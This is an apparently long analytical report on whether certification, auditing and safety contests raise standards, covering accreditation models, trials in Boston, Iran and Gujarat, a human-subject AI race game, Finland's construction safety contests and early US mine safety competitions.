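Accreditors inspect certifiers. Isman (2023), in *Three essays on the economics of voluntary certification*, modelled a single certifier that can save money by issuing certificates without checking anything. In the model, an accreditor makes the certifier do at least part of the work, so cheating saves less. But the accreditor also charges a fee every period, so the certifier has less future profit to lose if someone catches it cheating.

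In her numerical example, buyers value the certified quality at 1. Meeting the standard costs the firm 0.25, checking costs the certifier 0.25, and the public discovers one fake certificate in ten. By her formula, a certifier without accreditation stays honest only if it values next period's income at least 91% as much as current income. The most thorough accreditation lowers that threshold to 88% if the accreditor's fixed costs are 0.125 per period. Doubling the chance of discovery would lower it to 83% without an accreditor. The fixed costs would matter less if many certifiers shared them, but in this example accreditation seems to help only modestly, and much less than discovering more of the fake certificates would.

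The effect of accreditation also depends on what buyers know. If they can't tell whether accreditation is any good, the certifier has no reason to pay for it, and a government or the owner of the label has to make it compulsory. If they trust any accreditation, a for-profit accreditor competing with a public one can charge the same fee and check nothing. The accreditor then has the same conflict of interest as the certifier, so Isman concludes that accreditors shouldn't be profit-maximising companies. Her model has only one certifier, so it doesn't show how well accreditation restrains competing certifiers.

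In another essay in the thesis, Isman modelled competing certifiers using data on forests that held an FSC certificate at some time between 2015 and 2019. Several companies certify forests for the same FSC label, and she found that forest managers would pay substantially more for lenient certifiers. She then simulated what would happen if the accreditor excluded the most lenient ones. Certified forests improved, but some managers left, since a voluntary scheme can't force its worst members to stay. As the minimum strictness increased, the average quality of all the forests, certified or not, first rose and then fell.

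### When rival certifiers stay strict

In the example with two certifiers, each stays strict if the chance of exposure times the loss from exposure is more than the extra fees it would earn by being lax. At present the expected loss is 0.1 × 200 = 20 and the extra fees are 30, so neither stays strict.

Raising the chance of exposure above 15% would keep both certifiers strict. Piccolo and Shapiro (2022), in *Credit Ratings and Market Information*, showed that trading in credit risk can raise the chance of exposure, even with several rating agencies, because prices reveal an agency's mistakes. Safety certificates have no such market, so somebody has to investigate accidents and publish which certifier approved the firm. A fine of more than 100 for a lax certifier, on top of its lost income, would also keep both certifiers strict.

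The extra fees are probably the easiest part to change. If a firm that fails can't go to the other certifier, the gain from laxness falls from 30 to 15, and strictness is more profitable. If applicants pay in advance whatever the result, a certifier gains nothing by passing those of its own applicants that should fail. It can still collect fees from the 20 firms that its rival fails, but these would just equal the risk. Bolton and colleagues recommend payment in advance together with compulsory publication of every rating, so that a firm can't hide the bad ones. They add that somebody should oversee the agencies' methods, because an agency that has already been paid has less reason to work carefully.

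None of this is enough if firms know from the start which certifier is easier. With payment in advance, the lax certifier could attract all 50 of its rival's applicants, gaining 50 while risking 20. Buyers could prevent this by refusing the easier certificate, but where they don't bear the harm, an insurer or a regulator would have to refuse it instead. Otherwise someone other than the firm has to choose the certifier, as researchers arranged for pollution auditors in a trial in Gujarat. A certifier that is assigned clients at random and paid a fixed fee for each gains nothing by passing bad firms. It can still save money by skipping inspections, so someone has to recheck a sample of its work.

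## Trials and laboratory games

Researchers have tested parts of the idea of a race to the top. They have studied whether building workers respond to a safety score, whether rewards keep working, whether auditors become honest when firms can't choose them, and how people play a race in which recklessness helps them win. They have not run the best test, which would be to start safety contests in randomly chosen towns.

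### Rewarding a whole building site

The closest thing to a randomised trial of a safety contest tested B-SAFE, a programme that rewards everyone on a building site when the site's conditions score well, on eight commercial sites around Boston. Three general contractors and one property owner each supplied two sites. Researchers randomly assigned one site in each pair to use B-SAFE for four to six months, while the other kept its usual safety programme.

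On the B-SAFE sites, a safety manager employed by the contractor or owner inspected the work every week and recorded what was safe and what was not. Posters showed the percentage of safe observations for the whole site and for each subcontractor. If the site beat its monthly target of about 95%, everyone got a catered lunch and a chance to win a parking pass or a petrol voucher. The target was the median monthly score at similar sites over the previous year, so an ordinary site could reach it. Five months of the programme cost about $3,055 per site, plus an hour of staff time a week.

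The main outcome was safety climate, meaning workers' sense of what their site really rewards when safety conflicts with other goals, such as speed. The researchers measured it with five survey questions, scored out of 50 in total. Of the 1,289 workers who answered the first survey, 615 also answered a later one. Many of the others had left the site, since only about half of construction workers stay on a site for more than a month.

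| Pair | B-SAFE site: first score | Change | Comparison site: first score | Change | B-SAFE advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.3 | +1.1 | 43.9 | −1.9 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 43.9 | +0.5 | 44.5 | −1.2 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 38.4 | +1.9 | 42.9 | +0.1 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 42.7 | −0.6 | 42.3 | −1.3 | 0.7 |

After adjusting for differences between the pairs and between the workers, the researchers estimated B-SAFE's effect at 1.64 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 2.9. This is small relative to the standard deviation of individual workers' scores, which was about 7 points. More than half of the unadjusted difference came from a decline at the comparison sites.

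The B-SAFE site did better in all four pairs, but with so few pairs, that would happen one time in sixteen even if the programme did nothing. The B-SAFE sites were also, by chance, about twice as large as the others. The site with the lowest first score improved most, which is encouraging if the aim is to raise the lowest standards, although an unusually low score tends to rise the next time anyway.

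The trial was far too small to show whether B-SAFE prevented injuries. If building workers have 3 injuries per 100 workers a year, the 877 workers who answered the first survey on B-SAFE sites would have had about 11 injuries in five months, even if all of them had stayed that long. Preventing a third of these would have made a difference of about four injuries, which could easily be due to chance.

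The evidence about competition comes mostly from what workers said. On the B-SAFE sites, 76% knew how their company's safety score compared with those of other subcontractors, against 24% on the other sites. In focus groups with 33 B-SAFE workers, the researchers noticed what they called "collaborative competition", in which workers wanted their own employer to beat the other subcontractors but also wanted the whole site to do well. One said that "no sub wanted to mess up and cost the other guys" their lunch.

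Subcontractors are separate firms, so this is some evidence that firms' workers care about a public ranking. But the lunch depended on the whole site's score, so no firm could win it by beating another, and everyone had a reason to help the least safe subcontractor. In an ordinary safety contest, the leader gains nothing by helping a rival. There was also no extra reward for exceeding the target.

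The trial therefore provides little evidence about firms that compete for contracts, and even less about the worst of them. The researchers invited seven contractors and owners, and the four that agreed already had sophisticated safety programmes. A firm that took safety lightly was unlikely to qualify, because every site had to be using inspection software before the trial began.

### Whether rewards keep working

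A race to the top would have to last for years, so it matters whether people get used to the reward. *Surprising Incentive* (Ghasemi, Mohammadfam and colleagues, 2015) followed workers for a year on two power-plant building projects run by the same Iranian company. Both projects already gave rewards every three months for using protective equipment properly, reporting dangers and suggesting improvements. One project, with 342 workers, switched to giving rewards within a week of the behaviour, while the other, with 402 workers, kept the three-month schedule.

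Each reward on both projects was worth between $5 and $15. Some workers received cash and others household appliances, and a worker whose rewards totaled $100 could go on a pilgrimage.

| Share of workers | Before | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used protective equipment properly, quick rewards | 6% | 22% | 31% | 26% | 22% |
| Used protective equipment properly, quarterly rewards | 8% | 13% | 16% | 13% | 12% |
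| Reported unsafe conditions, quick rewards | 17% | 41% | 39% | 33% | 28% |
| Reported unsafe conditions, quarterly rewards | 18% | 28% | 19% | 16% | 13% |

The effects of surprise rewards seem to last longer than Ghasemi and colleagues concluded. They wrote that such rewards work only in the short term and that a company should change them every six months or year to keep them surprising. On the project with quick rewards, the use of protective equipment did decline after six months, but a year after the switch it was still almost twice as common as on the other project. Reports of unsafe conditions declined on both projects, and the gap between them was slightly wider after twelve months than after three. Reports of near misses didn't decline. After a year, 21% of workers on the project with quick rewards were making them, compared with 7% on the other.

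A bigger problem is that the projects weren't chosen at random. After a year, 20% of workers on the project with quarterly rewards suggested safety improvements, compared with 4% on the project with quick rewards, even though the quick rewards also covered suggestions. Ghasemi and colleagues think that earlier training might explain this. If so, another difference between the projects could also explain the results that favoured quick rewards. The study didn't measure injuries either, and workers may have reported more near misses because they became more willing to report them or because the site became more dangerous.

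In a smaller experiment, Ahmed and Faheem (2020, *How Effectively Safety Incentives Work?*) divided 89 workers from three Pakistani manufacturers into two similar groups and offered one group safety incentives. That group's motivation and safety performance had improved a month later, but here too the gains were wearing off after three months.

In both countries, workers earned rewards for their own behaviour, regardless of what others did. A contest might hold people's attention longer because a rival can always overtake them, but neither study tested this.

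### What the score should reward

Rewards may matter less than what they get a firm to do. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 100 studies of 120 attempts to prevent workplace accidents, based on a search for studies up to July 2015. Only 16 were randomised trials, and the reviewers judged about a third of all the studies to be of high quality.

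The most effective measures were engineering controls, which remove a hazard or physically separate people from it. They worked best when nobody had to decide to use them. For example, a guard rail protects a roofer who is too tired or hurried to put on a harness. Measures aimed at a whole group or organisation also did better than attempts to change individuals' behaviour. Training alone did little. Government enforcement had smaller effects than engineering controls, but it worked fairly consistently and can reach very many workers.

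By this standard, the programmes in Boston and Iran focused on fairly weak measures. Dyreborg and colleagues found that efforts to improve safety climate had modest effects, at least in short follow-ups, and protective equipment depends on each worker choosing to use it every day. A contest would probably prevent more injuries if firms earned most of their points for physical safeguards such as machine guards. The effects might also fade less, since guards stay in place after people lose interest in the prize.

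The review is much less helpful on whether contests and certificates themselves work. Dyreborg and colleagues put certification, audits and rankings of firms under "soft regulation", and judged the evidence on audits and certification to be limited or insufficient. By 2015 few good studies had tested whether these schemes prevent accidents, so the rating doesn't show that they fail. We have to look at pollution, rather than accidents, to find a large randomised trial of auditing.

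### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a trial in the Indian state of Gujarat in which some factories could no longer choose their own auditors. Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire an auditor to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. The two-year experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories.

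About half of the plants kept the old system, in which they chose and paid their own auditors. Their auditors reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke. Independent engineers then measured the same plants, usually within weeks, and found 59% above the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of the readings as legal. The false figures tended to be just under the limit, presumably because much lower ones might have attracted attention.

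Price competition had made honest work difficult. Plants under the old system paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors probably skipped some measurements, because they would have lost money by taking them all at the usual price.

Duflo and colleagues changed four things for the other half of the plants:

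- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, from 29% of readings to roughly 5%. Many audit firms worked under both systems at once, so better auditors can't explain the drop. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal when the researchers had assigned it to the plant. Most of the dishonesty therefore came from the way the market worked, not from a few dishonest auditors who could have lost their licences.

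All the treated plants got the whole package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. The pollution that auditors reported jumped at the start of the second year, when their pay began to depend on accuracy. Auditors also became more accurate at plants under the old system after engineers had recently rechecked one of their other clients. These comparisons weren't randomised, but they suggest that assigning auditors at random would have achieved less without the checks and the bonus.

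More honest audits also reduced pollution. About six months after the last audit, average pollution at the treated plants was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Part of this difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Almost all the improvement was in the highest fifth of readings. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily have been chance.

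The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity in fewer than 10% of cases when the plant was over the limit by less than half, but in over 70% when it was more than ten times over. Plants just above the limit therefore risked little by reporting honestly, unlike the dirtiest plants.

In Gujarat, the worst plants improved the most, the middle ones barely changed and the cleanest had no reason to do anything, whereas in the imaginary contest among ten building firms, the leaders improved and the worst two did nothing. The Gujarat pattern is much better for hazards where one terrible firm can do most of the damage. But it depended on a law that made audits compulsory and a regulator that could shut a plant down. If the audits had been voluntary, the dirtiest plants could have refused them. Even with the law, about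 30% of the plants in the experiment submitted no audit report in a typical year.

The experiment is strong evidence that auditors who compete for clients can lower standards, and that a different arrangement can raise them again. It is not evidence for a race to the top, because the plants weren't trying to be cleaner than one another and the treated auditors no longer had to compete for clients. It also shows that honest auditing can be affordable. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300, mostly on rough assumptions about the harm from pollution.

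### A race game about AI

Researchers cannot randomly assign AI developers to a more or less competitive industry, but they can ask people to play the part of a developer. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online to play in pairs as rival companies, and analysed the choices of 338 of them.

In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half. An Unsafe move also earned more money in that round. The game lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each.

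Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback grew with the player's share of Unsafe moves. For a player who had made only Unsafe moves, it was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

These rules create a strong temptation, as the expected earnings from a nine-round game show.

| Choices over nine rounds | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
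|---|---|---|---|
| Both players always choose Safe | 59 each | 59 each | 59 each |
| Both players always choose Unsafe | 61 each | 27 each | 7 each |
| One player chooses Unsafe once, the other never | 109 and 9 | 103 and 9 | 99 and 9 |

In the two riskier versions, a pair does far better if both players stay safe than if both are reckless. But a player can beat a rival who always plays safe with a single Unsafe move, which adds little risk. This resembles the close races in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a small cut in safety can decide who wins.

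From the second round onwards, players chose Unsafe 58% of the time. The figure was 64% when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% when it was either 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that players' general appetite for risk would affect their choices. Neither prediction came true. The researchers added the 10% version later, with a rather different group of players, so the difference in risk may not fully explain the gap between 64% and 56%.

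The rival's last move better predicted what a player would do. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were roughly twice as high if the rival had just done so. Players were therefore also more likely to choose Safe after a rival had chosen Safe. Such copying could support a race to the top as well as a race to the bottom. However, when Fernández Domingos and Han allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout the game, the link was less than half as strong and narrowly missed statistical significance.

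The finding in the paper's title, that falling behind drives people to be unsafe, is weaker still. It applies mainly after rounds in which both players had chosen Safe. Players who were behind were then more likely to switch to Unsafe, but the result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses, and only just (p = 0.048, against 0.113 in the other). After choosing Unsafe, by contrast, players who were ahead appeared more likely to choose it again. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for an effect of falling behind only after their original predictions had failed, so the experiment should be repeated before anyone relies on the finding.

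These players are poor stand-ins for AI companies. They spent about 20 minutes on the whole study and could earn a bonus of at most £5. An AI company has months to think about a decision, and investors and employees who can object to it. It also faces more than one rival and seldom knows exactly how far ahead or behind it is. The players may have been more reckless than companies would be, since losing £2 matters little.

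In another respect, the game gives too favourable a picture of AI developers. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an accident with a powerful model could hurt everyone. If players take large risks with their own winnings, there is little reason to expect them to be more careful when other people would bear most of the loss, unless they care about those people.

The game also offered no reward for being the safer player. It had no customers or recruits who preferred the careful company, so it lacked the incentives that Amodei's argument relies on. It can show how people behave when only speed is rewarded, but not whether a reputation for safety would change that behavior. A closer test of his claim would add a prize for the safer player and gradually raise it to find out how large it must be before the other player starts competing for it.

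## Finland's construction safety contests, 1991 to 2026

Finnish building firms have competed for safety prizes since 1991, when a regional contest began in Southwest Finland. Another began in 1997 in Uusimaa, the region around Helsinki, and a national one in 2010. Unlike the B-SAFE programme in Boston, these contests rank firms against one another, and they have run long enough for any early enthusiasm to wear off.

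Some of these dates come from Rakennusteollisuus RT's *The construction industry becomes safer by making* (2026). RT is the confederation of Finnish construction employers and helps to run the contests. Much of the other evidence comes from RT or from the inspectors who judge the entries. Both have reasons to think well of the contests, so their figures are more reliable than their opinions about whether the contests work.

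### How the contests work

In Uusimaa, the regional association of building employers organises the contest with trade unions, a property owners' body and the state's labour inspectors. Talonrakennusteollisuus' *Työturvallisuuskilpailu 2026* (2025) gives the current rules:

- Every member firm that runs a building site in the region takes part unless its managing director opts out by email.
- Inspectors choose the sites from the notices that builders file in advance, and score them during ordinary inspections.
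- A firm with at least two scored sites competes on their average, and each site also competes on its own score. Firms with a yearly turnover above €50 million compete separately from smaller ones.
- The best three in each group receive diplomas, and the firm with the highest average keeps a trophy for a year.

The organisers can disqualify a firm or site after a serious accident or for illegal conduct, such as exploiting workers.

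The prizes have almost no monetary value. The head of one small firm that won in 2025 promised the site's staff a lunch, according to Rakennusteollisuus RT's *Strong links in the chain in the Uusimaa safety competition* (2026). Firms presumably enter for the publicity, which the organisers mention as a benefit, and to impress clients and recruits.

Inspectors choose the sites in the Uusimaa contest, but in the national contest a firm can enter only its best ones. Under the rules in Talonrakennusteollisuus' *Valtakunnallinen talonrakentamisen työturvallisuuskilpailu 2025* (2024), each office of a firm could nominate one site per district, together with the site's client. Inspectors scored the entries on unannounced visits between March and June, and a single inspector then scored the ten best sites in a final. A death on a site ended its entry, even if the victim worked for a subcontractor.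 The national results cover only hand-picked sites, so they are weaker evidence about whole firms than the Uusimaa results.

### The TR index

An inspector scores a site by walking round it with a form and marking each item correct or incorrect. The items cover scaffolding and ladders, machines, protection against falls, working habits, electricity and lighting, tidiness and, in the current version, dust. The TR index is the percentage of items marked correct, so a site with 130 correct items and 14 incorrect ones scores 130 ÷ 144 = 90.3%.

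The best sites do far better than that. Rakennusteollisuus RT's *The best result in the Uusimaa occupational safety competition* reports that the top four in the 2025 contest for individual sites had about 2,000 correct observations between them and fewer than ten incorrect ones. Even with ten incorrect observations, their combined index would be 2,000 ÷ 2,010 = 99.5%.

The contests score site conditions instead of injuries because a site's injury record can be a matter of luck. In 2001 Marjamäki, then deputy head of the Uusimaa inspectorate, pointed out in *TR- ja MVR-mittarit* that a medium-sized Finnish site usually has one accident or none. A good injury record may therefore just mean that nobody happened to fall, whereas a site manager can raise the index by putting up guard rails.

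The index is useful only if it is related to accidents. *The validity of the TR safety observation method on building construction* (Laitinen, 1999) compared the two on 305 building sites, where inspectors made an average of 144 observations per site. Accident rates on single sites vary a lot by chance, so the researchers grouped the sites by index. The group with the lowest index had about three times the accident rate of the group with the highest.

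That is good evidence that the index measures something real, but weaker evidence that raising the index prevents accidents. A competent site manager may keep the site tidy and also prevent accidents in ways the index doesn't measure. If so, a careless manager who tidies up for the inspector would gain points without making the site three times safer. Two inspectors who promoted the method also co-wrote the study.

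Every item counts equally, so a missing guard rail lowers a site's score by the same amount as a blocked walkway. A site can score 98% and still have a fault that could kill somebody. In the record year of 2025, inspectors in Uusimaa found isolated serious faults in machines, scaffolding, fall protection and dust control.

The index is also too coarse to separate the best sites. Marjamäki reported that trained observers scoring the same site could agree to within five percentage points. But the top three sites in the 2025 national contest scored 99.49, 99.45 and 99.44, according to Rakennusteollisuus RT's *Construction industry occupational safety competitions promote safety* (2026). Three sites with one fault each would get those scores if inspectors checked 196, 182 and 179 items. If so, the winner came first because the inspector checked more items there.

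In the tournament model, a contest decided by luck gives firms less reason to try. The leading firms in the Finnish contests also have almost no room to improve their scores, even if dangers remain on their sites. The organisers could make the criteria stricter, as they have in Eastern Finland over the years.

### What happened when the contests began

Many Finnish building sites were in a terrible state during the recession of the early 1990s. Keijo Päivärinta, an inspector who helped to introduce the TR index, recalls that crews often put up a building's frame without any fall protection (Rakennusteollisuus RT, *In a coffee table discussion, Keijo Päivärinta tells*). Most large firms thought their safety was good until inspectors began to measure it, and some sites scored only about 30. On one site, the man in charge saw the long row of "wrong" marks on the form, and a carpenter immediately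 went to fix the railings.

Inspectors first used the index to judge a contest in 1997. The most encouraging evidence comes from the next few years. Marjamäki reported that the average index at the Uusimaa firms in the contest rose by more than ten percentage points in three years, and that the differences between their sites shrank considerably. He saw no similar trends at firms that did not enter.

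If the differences shrank while the average rose, the weaker sites must have improved more than the stronger ones. The opposite happened in the imaginary contest among ten firms, where the worst two did nothing. Marjamäki's comparison also accounts for entrants having been safer to begin with, but not for firms having entered because they had already decided to improve. He gave no figures for firms outside the contest, and his own inspectorate judged it.

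The size of the improvement is also uncertain. A later series from the inspectorate rises only from 74.3 in 1997 to 78.8 in 1999. Unless the two series cover different sites, most of Marjamäki's ten-point improvement must have come between the last measurements before the contest and its first year.

His comparison suggests that a contest can make its own entrants safer, but not that those entrants lead other firms to improve. In a race to the top, the firms outside the contest should have improved too, and apparently they didn't.

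### From 74 to 94 in Uusimaa

The inspectorate has published the average index for each of the 29 Uusimaa contests in Lupa- ja valvontavirasto's *Rakennusteollisuuden Uudenmaanpiirin turvallisuuskilpailu 2025 havaintoja* (2026). The chart doesn't label the years, but counting back from 2025 gives these dates:

| Year | Average TR index |
|---|---|
| 1997 | 74.3 |
| 2003 | 82.4 |
| 2009 | 93.5 |
| 2010 | 81.4 |
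| 2012 | 80.1 |
| 2016 | 91.5 |
| 2020 | 87.6 |
| 2024 | 91.1 |
| 2025 | 94.4 |

The 2025 figure is a record, but it beats the 2009 figure by less than one point. Between those years, the figure fell by 12 points in a single year. Building sites are unlikely to have become that much more dangerous so quickly. Stricter scoring could explain the fall, since a new government decree on construction safety came into force in 2009. Weaker firms joining the contest could also explain it. If 20 firms average 93 and another 20 join with an average of 70, the overall average drops to 81.5 even though no site has got worse.

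Weaker firms did join at about that time. In the early 2010s, Päivärinta and his colleagues divided building companies into two groups. Firms that voluntarily promoted safety, for example by entering a contest, needed less supervision. The inspectors concentrated on the other firms, and the number of contest entries multiplied.

Lighter supervision gave even small firms with no chance of winning a reason to enter, and once they entered, an inspector would show their managers what was wrong. The risk was that a firm could enter, change nothing and still be supervised less.

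Päivärinta thinks the policy worked. Lantto and Räsänen (2019) interviewed him and 30 people from building firms for *Rakennusalan työturvallisuuden kehitys*, an evaluation by the Finnish Institute of Occupational Health. He told them that several small and medium-sized entrants had risen from among the worst to the level of the best within a couple of years. This would be the contests' best result, but nobody other than the policy's architect has documented it. The Uusimaa averages rose from 80.1 in 2012 to 88.2 in 2014, which fits his account.

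### Small firms

The Uusimaa average mostly reflects the scores of large firms. In 2025, 36 firms took part, 19 of them in the class for smaller firms, and inspectors scored 132 sites. The large firms averaged 95.1 and the small ones 89.2. The overall average was 94.4, so the large firms must have had almost nine-tenths of the weight, presumably because inspectors have more to look at on big sites. Weighting the two classes by their numbers of sites would give about 92.

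The gap is much wider for some hazards than for others.

| Percentage of items correct, Uusimaa 2025 | Large firms | Small firms |
|---|---|---|
| Working habits, including protective equipment | 91.7 | 73.1 |
| Scaffolding, walkways and ladders | 88.7 | 77.7 |
| Machines and equipment | 94.1 | 86.1 |
| Protection against falls | 94.4 | 88.7 |
| Electricity and lighting | 99 | 98 |
| Tidiness and waste | 96.5 | 96.1 |
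| Dust | 97.4 | 97.5 |

Small firms keep their sites as clean as large ones do, but inspectors found faults in more than a fifth of their scaffolding items and more than a quarter of their working habits. A firm can improve its index by sweeping the floor, and the winner of the 2025 national contest employed two full-time cleaners. Sweeping prevents trips and lung disease, but it doesn't protect workers from badly secured scaffolds, which the national contest's chief judge considers the biggest safety problem on sites today.

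Very few firms are in contention for first place. NCC, YIT and Skanska, three of the country's big builders, won every title for large firms from 2000 to 2010, according to the list of winners in Rakennusteollisuus RT's *Southwest Finland and Satakunta occupational safety competitions*. In Uusimaa in 2025, NCC's sites took the first four places in their class. Most entrants can presumably aim only for a respectable score.

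Even the small entrants are probably safer than the firms that never enter. Only a fraction of Finnish construction firms use the TR index, according to Rakennusteollisuus RT's *The TR meter is one of the most important tools*, and builders in the provinces and small towns use it least. The contests in Uusimaa and Eastern Finland are mainly for members of the employers' association, and Lantto and Räsänen note that member firms have generally been safer than the rest of the industry.

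Rakennusteollisuus RT's *Systematic development work and investment in safety observations brought the award* (2023) claims that contest entrants have fewer accidents than other firms. The selection effect alone could explain this difference.

### Leaders up, laggards down in Eastern Finland

The gap between the best and worst entrants widened most clearly in the 2025 Eastern Finland contest. The average index was 94, the contest's highest ever, and the top 20 firms averaged just over 98. But the weakest firms, which had been improving, got worse, according to Rakennusteollisuus RT's *The tip continued to improve, the tail not so much*. Scores ranged from 76 to 100. A score of 76 means 24 faults per 100 items inspected, about twelve times the average for the top 20.

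The inspector in charge, Arto Liukkonen, saw no clear reason for the wider gap and didn't think the construction recession directly explained it. The leaders already score close to 100, so the gap can only grow much if the lowest scores fall.

Accidents that kept someone off work also rose, happening at 16 of the participating firms' sites, four times as many as in the previous few years. None was serious, and RT said the number wasn't exceptionally large. A count this small can change a lot when firms have more work or report more carefully. Even so, the best average index on record came in a bad year for accidents, which suggests that the index is not a reliable substitute for injury figures.

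The organisers had anticipated the problem of the weakest firms and had added a prize for the most improved firm, to raise safety where it was most needed. In 2025 the prize went to Rakennusliike Konttinen, which by its chief executive's count had just won one of the contest's classes for the sixth year in a row. A prize for improvement is sensible, but to reach the weakest firms this one would have needed a rule excluding former winners.

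One year in one region is weak evidence about contests in general, but Janne Hokkanen, a chief inspector at the national authority, also thinks differences between construction firms have grown. The contests seem to have narrowed the gap between entrants in the late 1990s, when almost everybody had a lot to fix, but there is no good evidence that they still do.

### Inspections, laws and clients

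Contest visits are also inspections, so inspection rather than rivalry may explain some of the improvement. In Uusimaa in 2025, inspectors issued about 50 formal warnings and 360 milder instructions to employers on the 132 sites. In Eastern Finland, they issued 26 formal warnings and 255 milder instructions after 71 inspections. Dyreborg and colleagues found that government enforcement reduces accidents fairly consistently, so these visits could have done the same without a contest. RT's own safety expert, Henri Litmanen, believes the visits are why small and medium-sized firms improved so much.

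The 2009 decree, which particularly emphasised lifting and work at heights, is another rival explanation. Päivärinta, one of the contests' strongest supporters, told Lantto and Räsänen that the decree had a significant effect on safety across the industry, and that the measurements and contests helped to put it into practice immediately. He makes a fairly modest claim for the contests themselves, which he thinks had their greatest effect in about the late 1990s and have mostly maintained the standard since then.

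We can't tell from national accident figures whether the contests reduced accidents. Finnish construction had 18,359 workplace accidents in 2007 and 14,586 in 2017, a fall of 20%, although people worked more hours in 2017. But the number fell by about as much, roughly 3,800, between 2008 and 2009 alone, when the financial crisis hit construction. It fell by another 14% between 2011 and 2014, years Päivärinta considers especially good. All these figures include the many firms that never entered a contest.

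In those years the industry also ran its own campaign to reach zero accidents by 2020, which Lantto and Räsänen were evaluating. They attributed most of the decade's progress to better attitudes, more and better protective equipment, and the money and attention that firms put into safety. They mentioned contests as one form of that attention. Their evidence on causes comes largely from interviews, so it shows what people in the industry believe.

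Some firms greatly reduced accidents through their own programmes. *Accident Rate Down From 57 to 9 in Five Years* reports that Skanska's Finnish business cut its lost-time accidents from 57 to 9 per million working hours between 2005 and 2009, with a safety programme closely tied to its production planning. Skanska also won the contest in Southwest Finland in 2006 and 2008. The desire to win may have encouraged Skanska to pursue the programme, or it may have won because of the programme.

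Clients can demand safety without a contest. When Skanska and NCC built the second phase of the Sello shopping centre near Helsinki between 2003 and 2005, the client set a target of 85 for the TR index. The builders aimed for 87, and their weekly scores ranged from 86 to 98.6. EU-OSHA's *Use of good safety management practices (Finland)* reports 7.2 accidents per million working hours at the site, against a sector average of 73.1. Such a prominent project, with hand-picked subcontractors, would probably have been safer than average even without the target.

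Many developers now require an index of at least 90, and large builders pass the requirement on to their subcontractors. Peab, another big builder, expects 95 on its weekly rounds and can remove a subcontractor from the site for serious violations. Some firms had tied site managers' bonuses to the index by 2001.

The contests' most useful legacy may be that they made the index familiar, so clients could write it into contracts. A contract that requires a score of at least 90 matters even to a firm that could never win a trophy, because the firm loses the work if it falls short. Such contracts raise the minimum standard for every firm that wants those clients, but not for a small builder whose customers have never heard of the index.

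### The halt in 2026

At the start of 2026, Finland abolished the regional agencies that employed its labour inspectors and moved the inspectors to a single national authority. Eastern Finland, which had held contests for more than a decade, held none that year. Rakennusteollisuus RT's *The occupational safety competition in the building construction industry has ended* left open whether the contests would resume.

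Uusimaa had published the rules for its thirtieth contest, but Rakennusteollisuus RT warned that it could be the last because the new authority had changed its approach to judging. The authority has since indicated that regional contests won't continue in their previous form. The national contest continues. RT's *National occupational safety competition 2026* announced that the authority's inspectors would take part in that year's round, which covers roads and other infrastructure. But the national contest includes only sites that firms nominate, so it is a poor replacement for visits to sites that inspectors choose themselves.

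The contests, though presented as voluntary, depended on the state for a judge whom the firms neither chose nor paid. Employers could hire private scorers instead, but those scorers would have a reason to please the firms they judge.

Lapti, a construction company that won two awards in the last Eastern Finland contest, says it will keep measuring safety on its sites, bring in outsiders to do some of the measuring and keep rewarding workers for safety. Companies like Lapti are the least likely to let their safety standards fall. Pasi Pitkänen, who chairs the regional employers' association, fears that the differences between firms will grow.

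The halt in Eastern Finland could allow a better test of the contests than anything in their first 35 years. If inspectors kept scoring a random sample of sites there and in a region that still had a contest, they could see whether scores fell faster where the contest had stopped, and whether they fell most at the weakest firms. Detecting a difference from injury figures alone would take years, because even in 2025, a bad year, only 16 of the participating firms' sites had lost-time accidents.

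## Contests judged on injury counts

The US Bureau of Mines, a federal agency, started the National Safety Competition in 1925, 66 years before Finnish builders had their first regional safety contest. It ranked mines and quarries by the working time their employees lost to injuries. Unlike the Finnish contests, which scored conditions on site, it scored injuries, so luck and concealment could affect the result. A low injury count is also poor evidence that a disaster is unlikely.

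### The Sentinels of Safety

*National Safety Competition of 1928* (Adams, 1929) describes a contest in which mines competed within groups of roughly the same kind, such as anthracite mines, metal mines or quarries. The winner was the mine that lost the fewest days to accidents in proportion to the hours its employees worked. If several mines lost no days, the one whose employees had worked the most hours won.

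The prize was a bronze statue, "Sentinels of Safety", which shows a mother and infant welcoming the father home from the mine. The winner kept it for a year, and every worker there received a certificate (Adams and Lawrence, 1940, *National Safety Competition of 1939*). The Bureau believed such a prize held people's interest and turned individual caution into a group effort (Machisak, 1960, *The National Safety Competitions Of 1948-58*).

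The companies supplied their own accident records, the Bureau added up the figures, and a committee confirmed the winners. The committee included the president of the American Federation of Labor and officials from several trade associations (Adams, 1930, *The National Safety Competition of 1929*). Having a trade unionist on the committee may have made the contest more credible, but he couldn't know whether a company had left injuries out of its records.

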